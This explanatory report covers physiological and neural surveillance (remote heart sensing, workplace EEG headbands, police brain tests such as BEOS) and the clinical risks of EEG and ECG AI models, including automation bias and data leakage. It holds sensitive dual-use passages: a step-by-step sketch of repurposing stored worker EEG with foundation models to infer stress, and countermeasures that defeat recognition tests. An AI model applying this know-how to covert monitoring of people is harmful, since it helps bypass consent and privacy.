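| Kind of monitoring | What the monitor needs | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Making someone wear a sensor | Power over the person, and some cooperation | Refuse at a cost, or spoil the signal by moving |
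| Reusing data from a device worn by choice | Access to stored data through a contract, purchase, warrant or theft | Little, and they may never find out |
| Sensing from a distance | A camera, radar or laser, and a fairly still person | Little, unless they know about the sensor |

EEG is hard to record secretly because the signal is weak. Voltages on the scalp are typically 10 to 100 millionths of a volt, while the heart produces about a thousandth of a volt at the skin. EEG electrodes have to touch the head or sit very close to it, and electrical signals from a clenched jaw can mask the brain's. MEG sensors don't need to touch the skin, but the magnetic fields they measure are hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. No known method can record either signal from across a room.

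A company could hide the purpose of a sensor more easily than the sensor itself. For example, Emotiv has sold earphones with EEG electrodes for use at work. The wearer knows the earphones are there, but may not know when they are recording or who receives the data.

Heart rate is much easier to measure from a distance. Each beat pushes blood into the skin and slightly changes its colour, and in 2008 researchers measured this with an ordinary camera in ordinary light from more than a metre away. A program averages the green values of the skin in each video frame and looks for the strongest rhythm in the plausible range:

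heart rate = 60 × the frequency f, between 0.7 and 4 Hz, at which the green signal has the most power.

If the strongest rhythm is at 1.2 Hz, the heart is beating 72 times a minute. Movement and poor light make the measurement less accurate, and it tends to work less well on darker skin.

Radio waves can detect the tiny chest movements caused by breathing and heartbeats. In 2015, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used them to measure breathing and heart rate with a median accuracy of 99%, even when the person was eight metres away or in another room. A year later, an MIT team used the same approach to distinguish four emotions in 12 people. The program was right 87% of the time when it had trained on the person's own data and 72% when it hadn't, compared with 25% for guessing. But the volunteers sat still and deliberately brought on each emotion, for example by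 recalling a memory. In everyday life, a fast pulse may be caused by fear or just by physical exertion.

Some claims about remote sensing are harder to check. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2019 that a laser built for the Pentagon could identify people by their heartbeat from 200 metres. An official put its accuracy at over 95% in good conditions. The person had to stay in one place for about 30 seconds, and the system would need an earlier recording of their heartbeat for comparison. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it outside tests.

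### Drivers, factory workers and call centres

Mining and trucking companies use SmartCap, a headband that fits inside a cap or helmet, estimates fatigue from EEG and warns the wearer. Its manufacturer, Wenco, says that the customer owns the data and that the data is stored in the cloud, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of a workplace surveillance bill. The customer is usually the employer. Wenco calls the measurements highly accurate, but the committee's analyst considers it an open question whether brain sensors and similar tools work as advertised. There is no well-known case of a company dismissing someone because of a SmartCap reading.

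Emotiv's pitch to employers goes beyond safety. California's labour federation quotes the company as telling employers that knowing a worker's true mental state is the key to a better return on investment. It is unclear how many employers have accepted this argument. The committee's analyst describes this broad class of surveillance tools as increasingly common, but the class includes software that analyses faces and walking. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) says few Californians have used neurotechnology.

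In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that factories and a state power company in China were using sensors in workers' caps to detect emotions such as anger and anxiety. An official at the power company credited the programme with about $315 million in extra profit. A manufacturer also told the newspaper that drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed railway regularly wore its caps, and that the caps detected fatigue with over 90% accuracy. The article is reasonable evidence that companies tried such caps, but the claims about profit and accuracy came from people with an interest in the technology, and no one has published data that outsiders could use to check them.

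Employers can also monitor emotion without putting anything on a worker's body. According to the labour federation, MetLife and Humana used software that analysed call-centre staff's speech, checked whether they sounded happy and receptive, and showed supervisors which workers it had corrected most often.

Even without an order, a financial penalty can pressure people to wear a device. In 2018 West Virginia's public insurance agency planned to charge state employees an extra $25 a month unless they shared fitness data through an app. Teachers objected, the plan became one of the grievances behind a statewide strike, and the agency dropped it.

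One argument for monitoring drivers for fatigue is that a driver who falls asleep endangers people who never agreed to that risk. A loaded mining truck can weigh more than 500 tonnes. In a 2018 study of dashboard videos from US drivers, about one crash in ten involved drowsiness. Tired people are also poor judges of when they are about to fall asleep, so telling them to stop when they feel sleepy isn't enough.

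There is some evidence that monitoring helps. A 2017 study of commercial drivers used a camera that detected closing eyes. Compared with silent recording, fatigue events fell by 66% when the camera sounded an alarm in the cab, and by 95% when the employer also received an alert and could respond. The study counted eye closures rather than crashes, and one of its authors worked for the camera's manufacturer.

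Telling the employer seems to save more drivers from falling asleep, which is an argument against showing the warning only to the driver. But an employer doesn't need a driver's EEG to send the driver on a break. The European Union requires new cars to have drowsiness warning systems, which must delete the data immediately and keep it from third parties. A fatigue headband could work the same way. Cameras may also make the headband unnecessary, although they can detect only visible signs of fatigue, and EEG might in principle show it sooner. California's AB 1883 would forbid employers to collect neural data even for safety.

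### The headbands in Jinhua

In 2018 and 2019, children at a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, wore EEG headbands made by BrainCo, a company that began at Harvard. The headbands had electrodes on the forehead and behind the ears, and a light on the front showed whether the software classified the child as concentrating. The teacher saw the concentration scores on a computer, and parents received them too. *The Wall Street Journal* filmed the headbands in use during lessons.

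It is much less clear that the scores measured attention. A neuroscientist told the newspaper that a loose electrode or a fidgeting child could disturb such readings. A child thinking hard about football might also score as attentive. One pupil said his parents punished him for low scores. After the video spread online in October 2019, local authorities told the school to stop using the headbands.

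In 2017 BrainCo told the education site EdSurge that it hoped to collect brain data from 1.2 million people and use AI on it to improve its detection of attention and emotion. There is no evidence that it reached that number. The plan resembles the way developers now build foundation models, except that some of the recordings would have come from children in classrooms, who can't easily refuse to wear a headband when the rest of the class is wearing one.

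### Brain tests in police investigations

Police tests based on EEG usually look for recognition. An examiner shows a suspect a series of details, a few of which only someone involved in the crime should know. If the murder weapon was a hammer, the list might also include a knife, a rope and a wrench. A larger P300 (the rise in voltage after something meaningful appears) for the hammer than for the other items suggests that the suspect recognises it.

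One response is too small to see among the brain's other activity, so the examiner repeats each item and averages the recordings. If the background varies by σ, then after n repetitions the remaining noise is about

σ / √n.

Averaging the responses to 40 showings of a picture of a hammer reduces the background noise from 20 millionths of a volt to about 3, small enough for a P300 of 5 to 10 millionths to stand out. This only works if the suspect sits reasonably still and keeps paying attention, which police can't easily force even if they can make the suspect wear the cap.

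A suspect can also cheat a recognition test. In a 2004 experiment with students who had committed a mock crime, the test detected 82% of those who didn't try to cheat, but only 18% of those who had learned to respond secretly to the irrelevant items, for example by wiggling a toe. Researchers later designed a version that resists this trick better. But even an accurate test can't distinguish a murderer who recognises the murder weapon from a witness who saw it, or from a suspect who heard about it during questioning.

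India has the longest record of using brain tests on suspects. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes the Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature (BEOS) test, which Indian police have used since the 2000s. The suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about the crime, while software looks for signs that they experienced the events described. This is more ambitious than detecting recognition, because the software would have to distinguish a memory of doing something from a memory of hearing about it.

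There is little evidence that Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature (BEOS) profiling, an EEG test, can detect whether a suspect remembers taking part in a crime. Moens (2026), in *The New York Times*, reports that police have used BEOS in hundreds of cases, including investigations of murder, rape and terrorism, although scientists outside India haven't validated it. A committee set up at the Indian government's initiative gave the test a poor assessment in 2008. That year, a trial court in Pune relied partly on a BEOS result when it convicted a woman of murdering her former fiancé. A higher court later released her on bail.

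In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that police may not force a suspect to take a lie detector test, a "truth serum" or a brain test related to BEOS, and that courts can't accept the results as evidence on their own. Police may still test people who consent before a magistrate, and Inside BCI notes that some suspects ask for BEOS in the hope of clearing their names. But suspects who know that the police offer the test may also fear that refusing will make them look guilty. An unreliable test can mislead investigators even if no court sees the result.

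Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In the US, Terry Harrington took a test called brain fingerprinting in 2000 to challenge his murder conviction. Iowa's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2003 because prosecutors had withheld police reports, not because of the test. According to the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler's research on neuroscientific evidence in law*, Canadian courts have considered evidence from neuroscience without treating it as decisive. Such evidence is a much wider category than tests like brain fingerprinting, and can include ordinary medical evidence that a defendant chooses to present.

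Other claims about police use have less evidence behind them. Dubai's police announced in 2021 that a brain test had helped them identify a suspect in a murder at a warehouse, but they published no error rate. The BBC reported the same year that an anonymous software engineer had described emotion-detecting cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. These cameras analysed faces rather than heartbeats, and the BBC could not inspect them.

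Prisons create a similar problem with consent. Speakers at a UN crime conference in 2025 described prisoners who felt they had to accept neurofeedback, a kind of training that uses live brain recordings, to avoid longer sentences. This account is second-hand, from Pirate Parties International's *Reflections from the 34th Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice*, which doesn't give enough detail to check the cases.

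### From a pacemaker to a courtroom

If a person already has a sensor in or on their body, police may be able to get its data with a warrant. In 2016 a man in Ohio, Ross Compton, told police that he had woken to find his house on fire, packed some belongings and thrown them out of a window. Police obtained a warrant for the data in his pacemaker. A cardiologist who studied his heart rate and rhythm thought it highly improbable that Compton could have done all this in the time he described, given his heart condition. Prosecutors charged him with arson and insurance fraud, and a judge allowed the data as evidence, but Compton died before trial.

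In 2018 police in California used a murdered woman's Fitbit to estimate when she died, because it had recorded her heart speeding up sharply, slowing and then stopping. They charged her stepfather, because a camera had recorded his car outside her house at the time. He died before trial.

These cases show that police already reuse heart data, and that doing so can serve a legitimate purpose. Few people would want police to ignore a murder victim's Fitbit. Compton's case is more troubling because he depended on his pacemaker and couldn't take it off, and because the cardiologist inferred what he was doing from signals meant for treating him.

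There is no comparable well-documented case involving a consumer EEG headset, perhaps partly because far fewer people own one. Company policies would do little to prevent one. According to Moens, more than half of the companies in the Neurorights Foundation's review explicitly allowed themselves to pass users' data to third parties. Police may also be able to get the data with a warrant or court order, whatever the policy says.

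### The UN report of October 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the possibility of monitoring people against their will in *Human rights in the administration of justice*, a report dated 27 August 2026 that his office presented to the General Assembly on 15 October. The report is entirely about neurotechnology in police work, courts and prisons. The previous report in the series, *Human rights in the administration of justice* (2024), was about digital technology and AI in general and had only a short section on neurotechnology.

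Guterres acknowledges potential benefits but warns that expansion beyond clinics "introduces significant risks", as quoted in *The UN warns about 'mind-reading' technology* (Klawans, 2026). His main objection extends beyond the possibility that the tests may fail. *Could your brain data be used against you?* (Global Issues, 2026) quotes his concern that treating brain signals as direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness could undermine how people understand and value each other. He also warns that governments could obtain recordings from gaming and wellness headsets, or that someone could introduce them as evidence. Inside BCI notes that he bases this warning on outside research, and it should count as a forecast, not a report of past events.

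His ten recommendations to governments include the following:

- Ban any compulsory or coercive use in the justice system. This covers lie detection, predictions about a person, programs that claim to read thoughts or memories, devices that alter brain activity, and unlawful monitoring of mental states.
- Require explicit consent that the person can withdraw, with access to an independent lawyer, and examine any claim of consent very strictly.
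- Have independent scientists check the reliability of a method before a court considers its results.
- Treat neural data as highly sensitive and limit its sale, storage and reuse.

The recommendations don't bind any government and have no deadline. If India followed them, the requirement for independent validation would probably matter more than the ban on coercion, because the Supreme Court has already prohibited forced tests. Police could still offer BEOS to suspects who consent, but a court would have to consider whether it works.

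Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnologies Impacts on Civil Criminal Justice Systems* (2026) argues that neurotechnology could make legal proceedings more accurate and fair if scientists validate it and the law protects people's rights. This is most plausible for uses such as measuring a brain injury in a compensation claim, where the injured person wants the test and doctors can check the result against other evidence. INTERPOL and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime are assessing how police could use neurotechnology responsibly.

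The UN report focuses on the justice system, so its proposed ban would not have stopped the Jinhua school or a company that gives headbands to its drivers.

### Do foundation models make monitoring cheaper?

BrainCo's headband, SmartCap and BEOS all appeared before the first influential EEG foundation model came out in 2021, so monitoring people did not require such a model. The concern is that foundation models could make it cheaper to add new functions to sensors that people already wear.

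Suppose a trucking company has stored a year of EEG from its fatigue headbands, and a manager now wants to know which drivers are stressed. Without a foundation model, the company would have to collect a large labelled dataset and build a stress detector. With one, it could proceed as follows:

1. Download a published model and turn the stored recordings into embeddings.
2. Ask a few drivers to report when they felt stressed, and use their answers as labels.
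3. Train a small classifier on those labels and apply it to everyone's recordings, including those from last year.

The drivers would not have to wear anything new, and the company could also analyze recordings from days when they thought the headband was checking only whether they were awake. To add a third function, such as tracking attention, the company would repeat the last two steps. NeurIPT would also make it easier to switch headsets, because Yu and colleagues give it each electrode's position so that it can handle different layouts without retraining.

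The saving may be smaller than this example suggests, because pretraining added little in some of Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' tests. A company can also check whether a fatigue detector works by comparing its output with closing eyes or missed signals, but it has no comparable check for attention or stress. If it uses supervisors' ratings as labels, the classifier may learn to predict which drivers the supervisors like.

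The evidence that recordings can reveal emotion is weaker still. A 2018 analysis of 202 experiments looked for a consistent bodily pattern, such as a particular change in heart rate or sweating, for each of several emotions. The patterns varied so much within each emotion that none had a reliable signature. More recordings can't fully solve this problem if anger affects people's bodies in different ways. An employer with months of recordings of each worker would still have an advantage over a stranger with a camera.

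Poor accuracy has done little to prevent monitoring so far. Indian police kept using BEOS long after the committee criticised it in 2008, and a child in Jinhua faced punishment over scores that nobody had shown to be meaningful. A cheap detector may therefore spread before anyone tests it, particularly if the people who buy it aren't the ones harmed by its mistakes. The trucking company's drivers would be safer from later uses of their EEG recordings if the headband calculated a fatigue score on the device and deleted the EEG straight away, because future models would have no recording to analyse.

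## What happens when clinicians rely on these models too much?

Doctors who rely too much on a model may accept its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Loss of skill develops more slowly, as doctors who seldom read a recording without help may get worse at it, and trainees may never learn to do it well. These problems differ from forced monitoring, because most patients want their hospital to read their EEG.

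If a program monitoring an intensive care patient's EEG misses a seizure, a doctor who would otherwise have looked through the recording might assume there was nothing to find. The program might also mistake the rhythmic tapping of chest physiotherapy for a seizure, and the doctor might give the patient a sedating drug they don't need.

ECG machines often print a suggested diagnosis at the top of the page, so the doctor can see it before looking at the recording. Needle EMG is more interactive, because the doctor chooses the next muscle to test based on what the last one showed. If a program wrongly labelled the first few muscles normal, the doctor could stop too early. This risk is plausible but not documented.

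Trainees learn what a normal EEG looks like by reading hours of uneventful recordings, some with harmless patterns that resemble disease. If a program shows them only the suspicious parts, they get less of this practice and may find it harder to judge whether the program is right, which they would still have to do.

### What wrong advice does to doctors

In a randomised experiment published in 2003, internal medicine residents in the US read ECGs with and without a computer's interpretation, and the researchers compared their answers with those of cardiologists. The residents identified 55% of findings correctly with the computer's help, compared with 49% without it.

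| Computer's interpretation | Residents' accuracy without it | Residents' accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53% | 68% |
| Wrong | 57% | 48% |

The fall from 57% to 48% could have been due to chance. But residents gave the same wrong answer as the computer 68% of the time when they could see its interpretation, compared with 35% when they couldn't, and that difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

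On these figures, the computer's advice would improve average accuracy even if it were wrong half the time, because correct advice raised accuracy more than wrong advice lowered it. However, average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and a missed heart attack matters far more than a mislabelled harmless beat.

The same problem occurs in ordinary care. In 2004, US researchers checked 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation and found that 442 of the labels, from 382 patients, were wrong. The doctor who had ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake for 92 of those patients, and 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including drugs to prevent blood clots. The study can't show how many of these doctors would have made the same mistake without the computer, but it does show that a doctor's check doesn't always protect the patient.

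Evidence from other specialties suggests that experience reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 46% among very experienced ones.

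The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) cites another 2023 result, in which a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. That study asked 457 US clinicians to find the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. An ordinary model raised accuracy by about three percentage points. The harmful models were deliberately made faulty, for example by favouring pneumonia in patients over 80, so the study shows how much damage a bad model can do but not how often hospitals use one.

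The best-known evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. Polish researchers reported in 2025 that doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. After the clinics began using AI for some patients, doctors found growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The clinics had not assigned patients to the two periods at random, so differences in patients or workloads may explain part of the fall. The result is still a warning for EEG, because reading EEG also depends on noticing small, irregular signs in a long and mostly normal record.

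### The Cleveland Clinic pilot

In August 2025, Cleveland Clinic announced that it would test Piramidal's EEG model in its neurological intensive care units. Physicians quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic to pilot AI brainwave monitoring in neuro ICU* called it an "AI co-pilot" that would support neurologists rather than replace them. Hanley and colleagues also describe the pilot as helping neurologists in real time. But the results published so far come from old recordings, so the model has not yet influenced treatment in this trial.

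Three senior EEG readers and three physicians first marked seizures and other patterns in thousands of hours of the hospital's recordings. According to Cleveland Clinic, the model then found nine out of ten seizures, and nine out of ten events it flagged were real. It also located the seizures within the brain about as reliably. Tests on other patterns, such as those caused by liver failure, were still under way in April 2026.

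The hospital calls the second figure 90% specificity, but specificity is the share of seizure-free periods that a program correctly leaves unflagged. The share of flagged events that are real is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how many seizures the patients have. If patients average r seizures a day, and the program finds 90% of them and raises f false alarms a day, then

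share of alarms that are right = 0.9r / (0.9r + f).

The table uses invented seizure rates and one false alarm per patient per day.

| Seizures per patient per day | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 8% |

The same program could therefore look excellent on recordings full of seizures and produce mostly false alarms on an ordinary ward. Cleveland Clinic's account doesn't give the number of patients, their seizure rate or the number of false alarms per hour, so nobody outside the hospital can tell which row of the table is closest to the truth. It also gives no separate results by age, sex or race.

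One false alarm a day is a realistic rate for an established program. A 2021 study compared Persyst 14, a commercial seizure detector, with three human experts on 2,805 hours of EEG from epilepsy monitoring units. On average, the program found 78% of the seizures an expert had marked, with 1.0 false alarms a day. The experts, compared with one another in the same way, found 73% to 85% of seizures, with 0.4 to 1.0 false alarms a day. The lead author worked for the program's maker, but the comparison is useful in showing that experts often disagree too.

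Imad Najm, who directs Cleveland Clinic's epilepsy centre, wants a central room for monitoring hundreds of beds, where the program sends suspicious recordings to a large screen. At one false alarm per patient per day, staff monitoring 300 beds would receive a false alarm about every five minutes. Technologists might then start dismissing alarms too quickly, which is the opposite of automation bias but also dangerous.

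The hospital expects the system to cut EEG review time from two or three hours to 10 to 15 minutes. Clinicians can save that much time only if they stop looking at most of the recording. Najm says their roles will shift from primary analysis to "verification and final interpretation". The summary links each flagged event to the original signal, so clinicians can easily check a false alarm, but it has no link to a seizure the system missed.

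One missed seizure may not matter much if the program catches the patient's next one. But some people's seizures look unusual, and the program may miss every seizure a patient like this has. Hospitals could look for such patients by having someone read a random sample of recordings in full, including those the program didn't flag.

In Cleveland Clinic's *Integrating AI Into EEG Evaluation and Epilepsy Care* (September 2026), Najm said the hospital was not yet using AI to review EEGs in clinical care. He hoped the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve the model in the last quarter of 2026 and that the hospital would then start using it on a small scale. He also said the model isn't trained to interpret an EEG in light of the patient's condition, so physicians would still need to do that.

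On 30 September 2026, Ceribell (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared other EEG software, which displays trends in the EEG. Such clearance covers a stated use and doesn't mean a product can interpret an EEG on its own.

### When a program recognises the patient

Hospitals considering a new model often have only published accuracy figures to judge it by, and many of these figures are far too high. One reason is that many models are tested on patients whose recordings were also used in training, so a model can score well by recognising the patients instead of their disease.

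Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, measured the effect in two public datasets. One had 121 children, about half of them with ADHD. The other had 149 adults, of whom 100 had Parkinson's disease. Aggul cut the recordings into two-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, and described every window with 252 measurements, such as the strength of each frequency at each electrode. A standard classifier learned to label the windows under two conditions:

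1. Aggul put 80% of the windows in the training set and 20% in the test set at random.
2. Aggul divided the people into eight groups, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth until each group had served as the test.

The first method leaks almost everything. The children's recordings gave 15,014 windows, or about 124 per child, so virtually every child in the test set was also in the training set. A typical test window also shares half of its signal with the window before it and half with the one after. The probability that at least one of those neighbours was in the training set is

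1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

For about 96% of typical test windows, the training data included at least half of the same signal, with the correct label.

Aggul reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ill people's windows labelled ill and the share of healthy people's windows labelled healthy. Guessing gives 50%, even when one group is larger. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, ran the same kind of comparison earlier, on 98 memory-clinic patients and 14 people with epilepsy. They used ordinary accuracy with equal amounts of data in each class, so guessing also gives 50%.

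| Task | People | Same people in training and test | New people in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD or not (Aggul) | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's or not (Aggul) | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Alzheimer's or milder complaints (Brookshire and colleagues) | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Seizure or not (Brookshire and colleagues) | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% |

The Alzheimer's program fell from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. For Parkinson's, ordinary accuracy on new people was 68%, but calling everyone ill would have been right about 67% of the time.

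The drop was smaller for seizures because each patient had recordings both with and without them, so the program could not give the right answer just by recognising the patient. But it could still learn what one person's seizures looked like and do worse on someone else's.

More advanced networks recovered some of the loss in Aggul's study. Counting each person once, the best of four reached 73% balanced accuracy for ADHD (95% interval 66% to 80%) and 64% for Parkinson's (55% to 72%). The intervals are wide even though each dataset had more than 15,000 windows, because cutting a recording into more windows doesn't add patients and so can't make the estimate much more certain. Aggul concludes that these results fall short of what a diagnosis would require.

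ECG programs have the same problem. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compares the two kinds of test on MIT-BIH, using an existing program. The program found 90.0% of a type of early heartbeat that starts above the main pumping chambers when beats from the same patient appeared in both the training and test data. It found only 9.7% when the test patients were kept out of the training data. A doctor who trusted the first figure would expect the program to miss one in ten of these beats in a new patient, but it would miss about nine in ten.

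Brookshire and colleagues found that only 17 of 63 published EEG studies clearly avoided using data from the same people for both training and testing. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, calls random splitting, which allows this overlap, "fundamentally flawed" for clinical use. Researchers still use it. *Detecting high-frequency brain disorder signals using dynamic mode decomposition from EEG* (August 2026) presented its own accuracy as an upper bound because training and test data could come from the same people. The label is honest, but readers who see only the accuracy figure could easily miss it.

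*The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compares five ways of dividing the data, using four networks, and offers guidelines for avoiding leaks between training and test data. The essential rule is that researchers should assign each person to training or testing before they cut up the recordings, and keep the test group out of every decision about the model.

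### New hospitals, new devices and neglected groups

Testing a program on patients who weren't in its training data doesn't show whether it will work in another hospital. Electrodes, amplifiers, patients and local habits of labelling seizures can all differ, so a program that has learned the conditions of one hospital may fail elsewhere.

A 2025 competition tested 28 seizure-detection programs on recordings that their developers could not see, covering 4,360 hours from 65 people. The winner found 37% of seizures, and 45% of its alarms were right. These results don't contradict the pilot's 90% figures, because not all the programs were foundation models and the recordings differed from Cleveland Clinic's. But the competition is a better guide to how a program can perform in a new place, because Piramidal had fine-tuned its model on Cleveland Clinic's data and the pilot tested it there.

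Foundation models might transfer better because they learn from many hospitals and devices. Hanley and colleagues think these models match and sometimes beat programs built for one task, and they cite AdaBrain-Bench, a comparison of models for brain-computer interfaces. They also hope hospitals could adopt a model without retraining it, and point to BrainWave, whose developers fine-tuned it on seizure data from a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic, and then applied it elsewhere.

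Results from consumer devices are less encouraging. Avramidis and colleagues compared how well several fine-tuned models recognised sleep stages in ordinary hospital recordings and in recordings from electrodes worn in the ears. For the hospital recordings, they tested only BrainCodes themselves and took the other models' scores from published work. The two datasets have five and six classes, so their raw scores aren't comparable. A fairer comparison rescales balanced accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect program scores 1. With C classes,

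rescaled score = (balanced accuracy − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C).

| Model | Hospital sleep recordings | In-ear sleep recordings |
|---|---|---|
| BrainCodes | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| REVE | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| CBraMod | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| LaBraM | 0.70 | 0.29 |

All four models lost much of their advantage over guessing on in-ear recordings, even after fine-tuning on them. This included REVE, which has 36 times as many parameters as BrainCodes. The in-ear dataset had only ten people and an extra class, so the device may not explain the whole drop. On recordings from the Muse headband, the models averaged between 71% and 82% at telling three mental states apart, but that test involved only four people and the results varied too much to rank the models.

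A program can also do well on average and badly for a particular group. In 2020, researchers at the Mayo Clinic tested an ECG program that detects weak hearts and was trained mostly on data from white patients. Given one patient with a weak heart and one without, it ranked the first higher 93% to 96% of the time in each of the five racial and ethnic groups they examined. An unbalanced training set doesn't always produce an unfair program, but the researchers only knew this after testing the program on each group.

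Standard EEG electrodes often make poor contact through thick, tightly curled hair, so the signal may be worse for many Black patients before any program analyzes it. Age matters too, because a newborn's EEG looks very different from an adult's. Avramidis and colleagues trained BrainCodes only on data from children and adolescents, and they do not claim that it can diagnose anyone.

### When the program helps

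The case for using these programs is strongest where no expert is available. Dina (2026), in *Only 27% of US hospitals can run an EEG. Epitel raised $26m*, describes a wireless EEG with four sensors that patients can wear for up to 30 days. Under its FDA label, it is a monitor, not a diagnostic device. A hospital without an EEG service can now collect recordings more easily, but it still needs someone to read them.

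Even well-equipped hospitals rarely watch an EEG continuously. Cleveland Clinic's technologists and physicians usually review recordings every one to two hours, and a full day's recording can take a technologist up to two hours to review. In the meantime, a patient can have a long seizure with no outward signs. An imperfect alarm that brings a technologist to the screen within a minute could therefore be better than an excellent reading an hour later.

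In a randomised trial published in 2020, staff in eight European neonatal units monitored newborns' EEGs with or without an AI program that detects seizures. The program did not help staff find more of the babies who had seizures. They recognised 26 of 32 with it and 34 of 38 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But it did help them notice when seizures were happening, which matters for treatment. With the program, they correctly identified 66% of the hours in which seizures occurred, compared with 45% without it.

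A smaller study in 2024 found a larger benefit. Eight medical professionals classified 100 short EEG samples from critically ill patients into six patterns, once on their own and once with a program that showed them similar examples experts had already labelled. Their average accuracy was 47% without the program and 71% with it. This is good evidence that such a tool can help people read difficult patterns in a laboratory test. It doesn't show whether patients would do better, or whether the examples helped readers reject the program's mistakes.

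The strongest trials concern ECG. In a US trial with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients, doctors who received the results of an AI program diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients within 90 days, compared with 1.6% under usual care. In a Taiwanese trial published in 2024, a program warned hospital doctors when a patient's ECG suggested a high risk of death. Among nearly 16,000 patients, 3.6% of those whose doctors could receive the warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others.

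In both trials, the program looked for something that doctors can't reliably see in an ECG, so it gave them new information instead of replacing their reading. That may be a safer role than drafting a routine interpretation, because the doctor has to order another test or examine the patient to act on the result. But neither trial tested the kind of general-purpose EEG model that Piramidal is developing.

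### Keeping the doctor's judgment independent

Doctors can reduce automation bias by recording their own reading before they see the program's. If the two readings differ, the doctor has a reason to look again. But this would cancel much of the time the program saves, so a busy hospital might reserve it for trainees and for a random sample of other recordings. Trainees would get practice, and the hospital could use the sample to check whether experienced readers were losing their skill.

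A program can also give the probability that each event is a seizure. These probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events rated 80% likely to be seizures really are. A doctor can then check the doubtful ones more carefully. But the probabilities may not be well calibrated at a new hospital. If seizures are rarer there, fewer than 80% of those events may be real, so each hospital would have to check the probabilities on its own patients.

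The evidence is mixed on whether explanations, a popular remedy, keep clinicians from relying too much on a model. In the 2023 study of breathing failure, some clinicians were shown which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased models, their accuracy fell by 9 percentage points, compared with 11 for clinicians who saw no explanation, and that difference could have been due to chance. A highlighted area may show a doctor which part of the image affected the result without revealing that the patient's age skewed it.

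Another option is to replace the complex model with a simpler one that doctors can inspect. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* tested this with three foundation models and a list of 63 established EEG measurements. The researchers removed the information about each measurement from a model to see whether its performance dropped. They then gave the measurements whose removal lowered performance to a simple classifier. On average, this classifier recovered 79% of the foundation model's advantage over a classifier that used random numbers.

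For detecting depression, the simple classifier recovered about 99%, so a hospital would have little reason to prefer the complex model. For stress, it recovered 56%, and much of the complex model's advantage came from something the familiar measurements don't capture. That could be a useful discovery about the brain or a shortcut that fails at another hospital.

None of these remedies can replace a prospective trial, in which researchers decide in advance what to measure and then follow new patients whose doctors use the program. For EEG, such a trial should count missed seizures, false alarms and unnecessary drugs as well as time saved. It should also compare doctors who have the program with doctors who don't, since a program's accuracy alone doesn't show how doctors will use it.

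In their ethics statement, Avramidis and colleagues warn that using BrainCodes in patient care without prospective validation and regulatory review "would be inappropriate". They also note that their clinical scores come from selected old recordings. The warning is sensible, but others can still ignore it when they use the published model, and the doctor who eventually sees the output may not have read it.

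### California's law on clinical decisions

California's Assembly Bill 1979 (AB 1979), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). They also may not let AI independently perform any clinical task that only licensed people may legally perform.

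The law covers any AI system whose prediction, classification or recommendation helps with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A seizure detector in a California hospital would clearly count. It could flag a recording, but the hospital couldn't use its output as the final interpretation if interpreting the recording requires a licence. The law wouldn't apply to Cleveland Clinic's hospitals in Ohio.

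*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents such protections under a heading about doctors making the final call, but the law guarantees less than that heading suggests. A doctor who is completely free to disagree with a program may still accept its mistakes, as the residents reading ECGs often did. The law also sets no minimum time for review, so it is unclear whether a hospital that gave doctors ten minutes to check a day of EEG would have taken reasonable steps.

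Newsom vetoed a related bill, AB 2575, on the same day. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, supported it as a way to let health workers override unsafe AI outputs without fear of retaliation. The bill would also have limited how far those responsible for a program could defend themselves by blaming a clinician who failed to override it. As Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains, Newsom objected that the bill would have made the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards. He didn't discuss the limit on blaming clinicians in his veto message.

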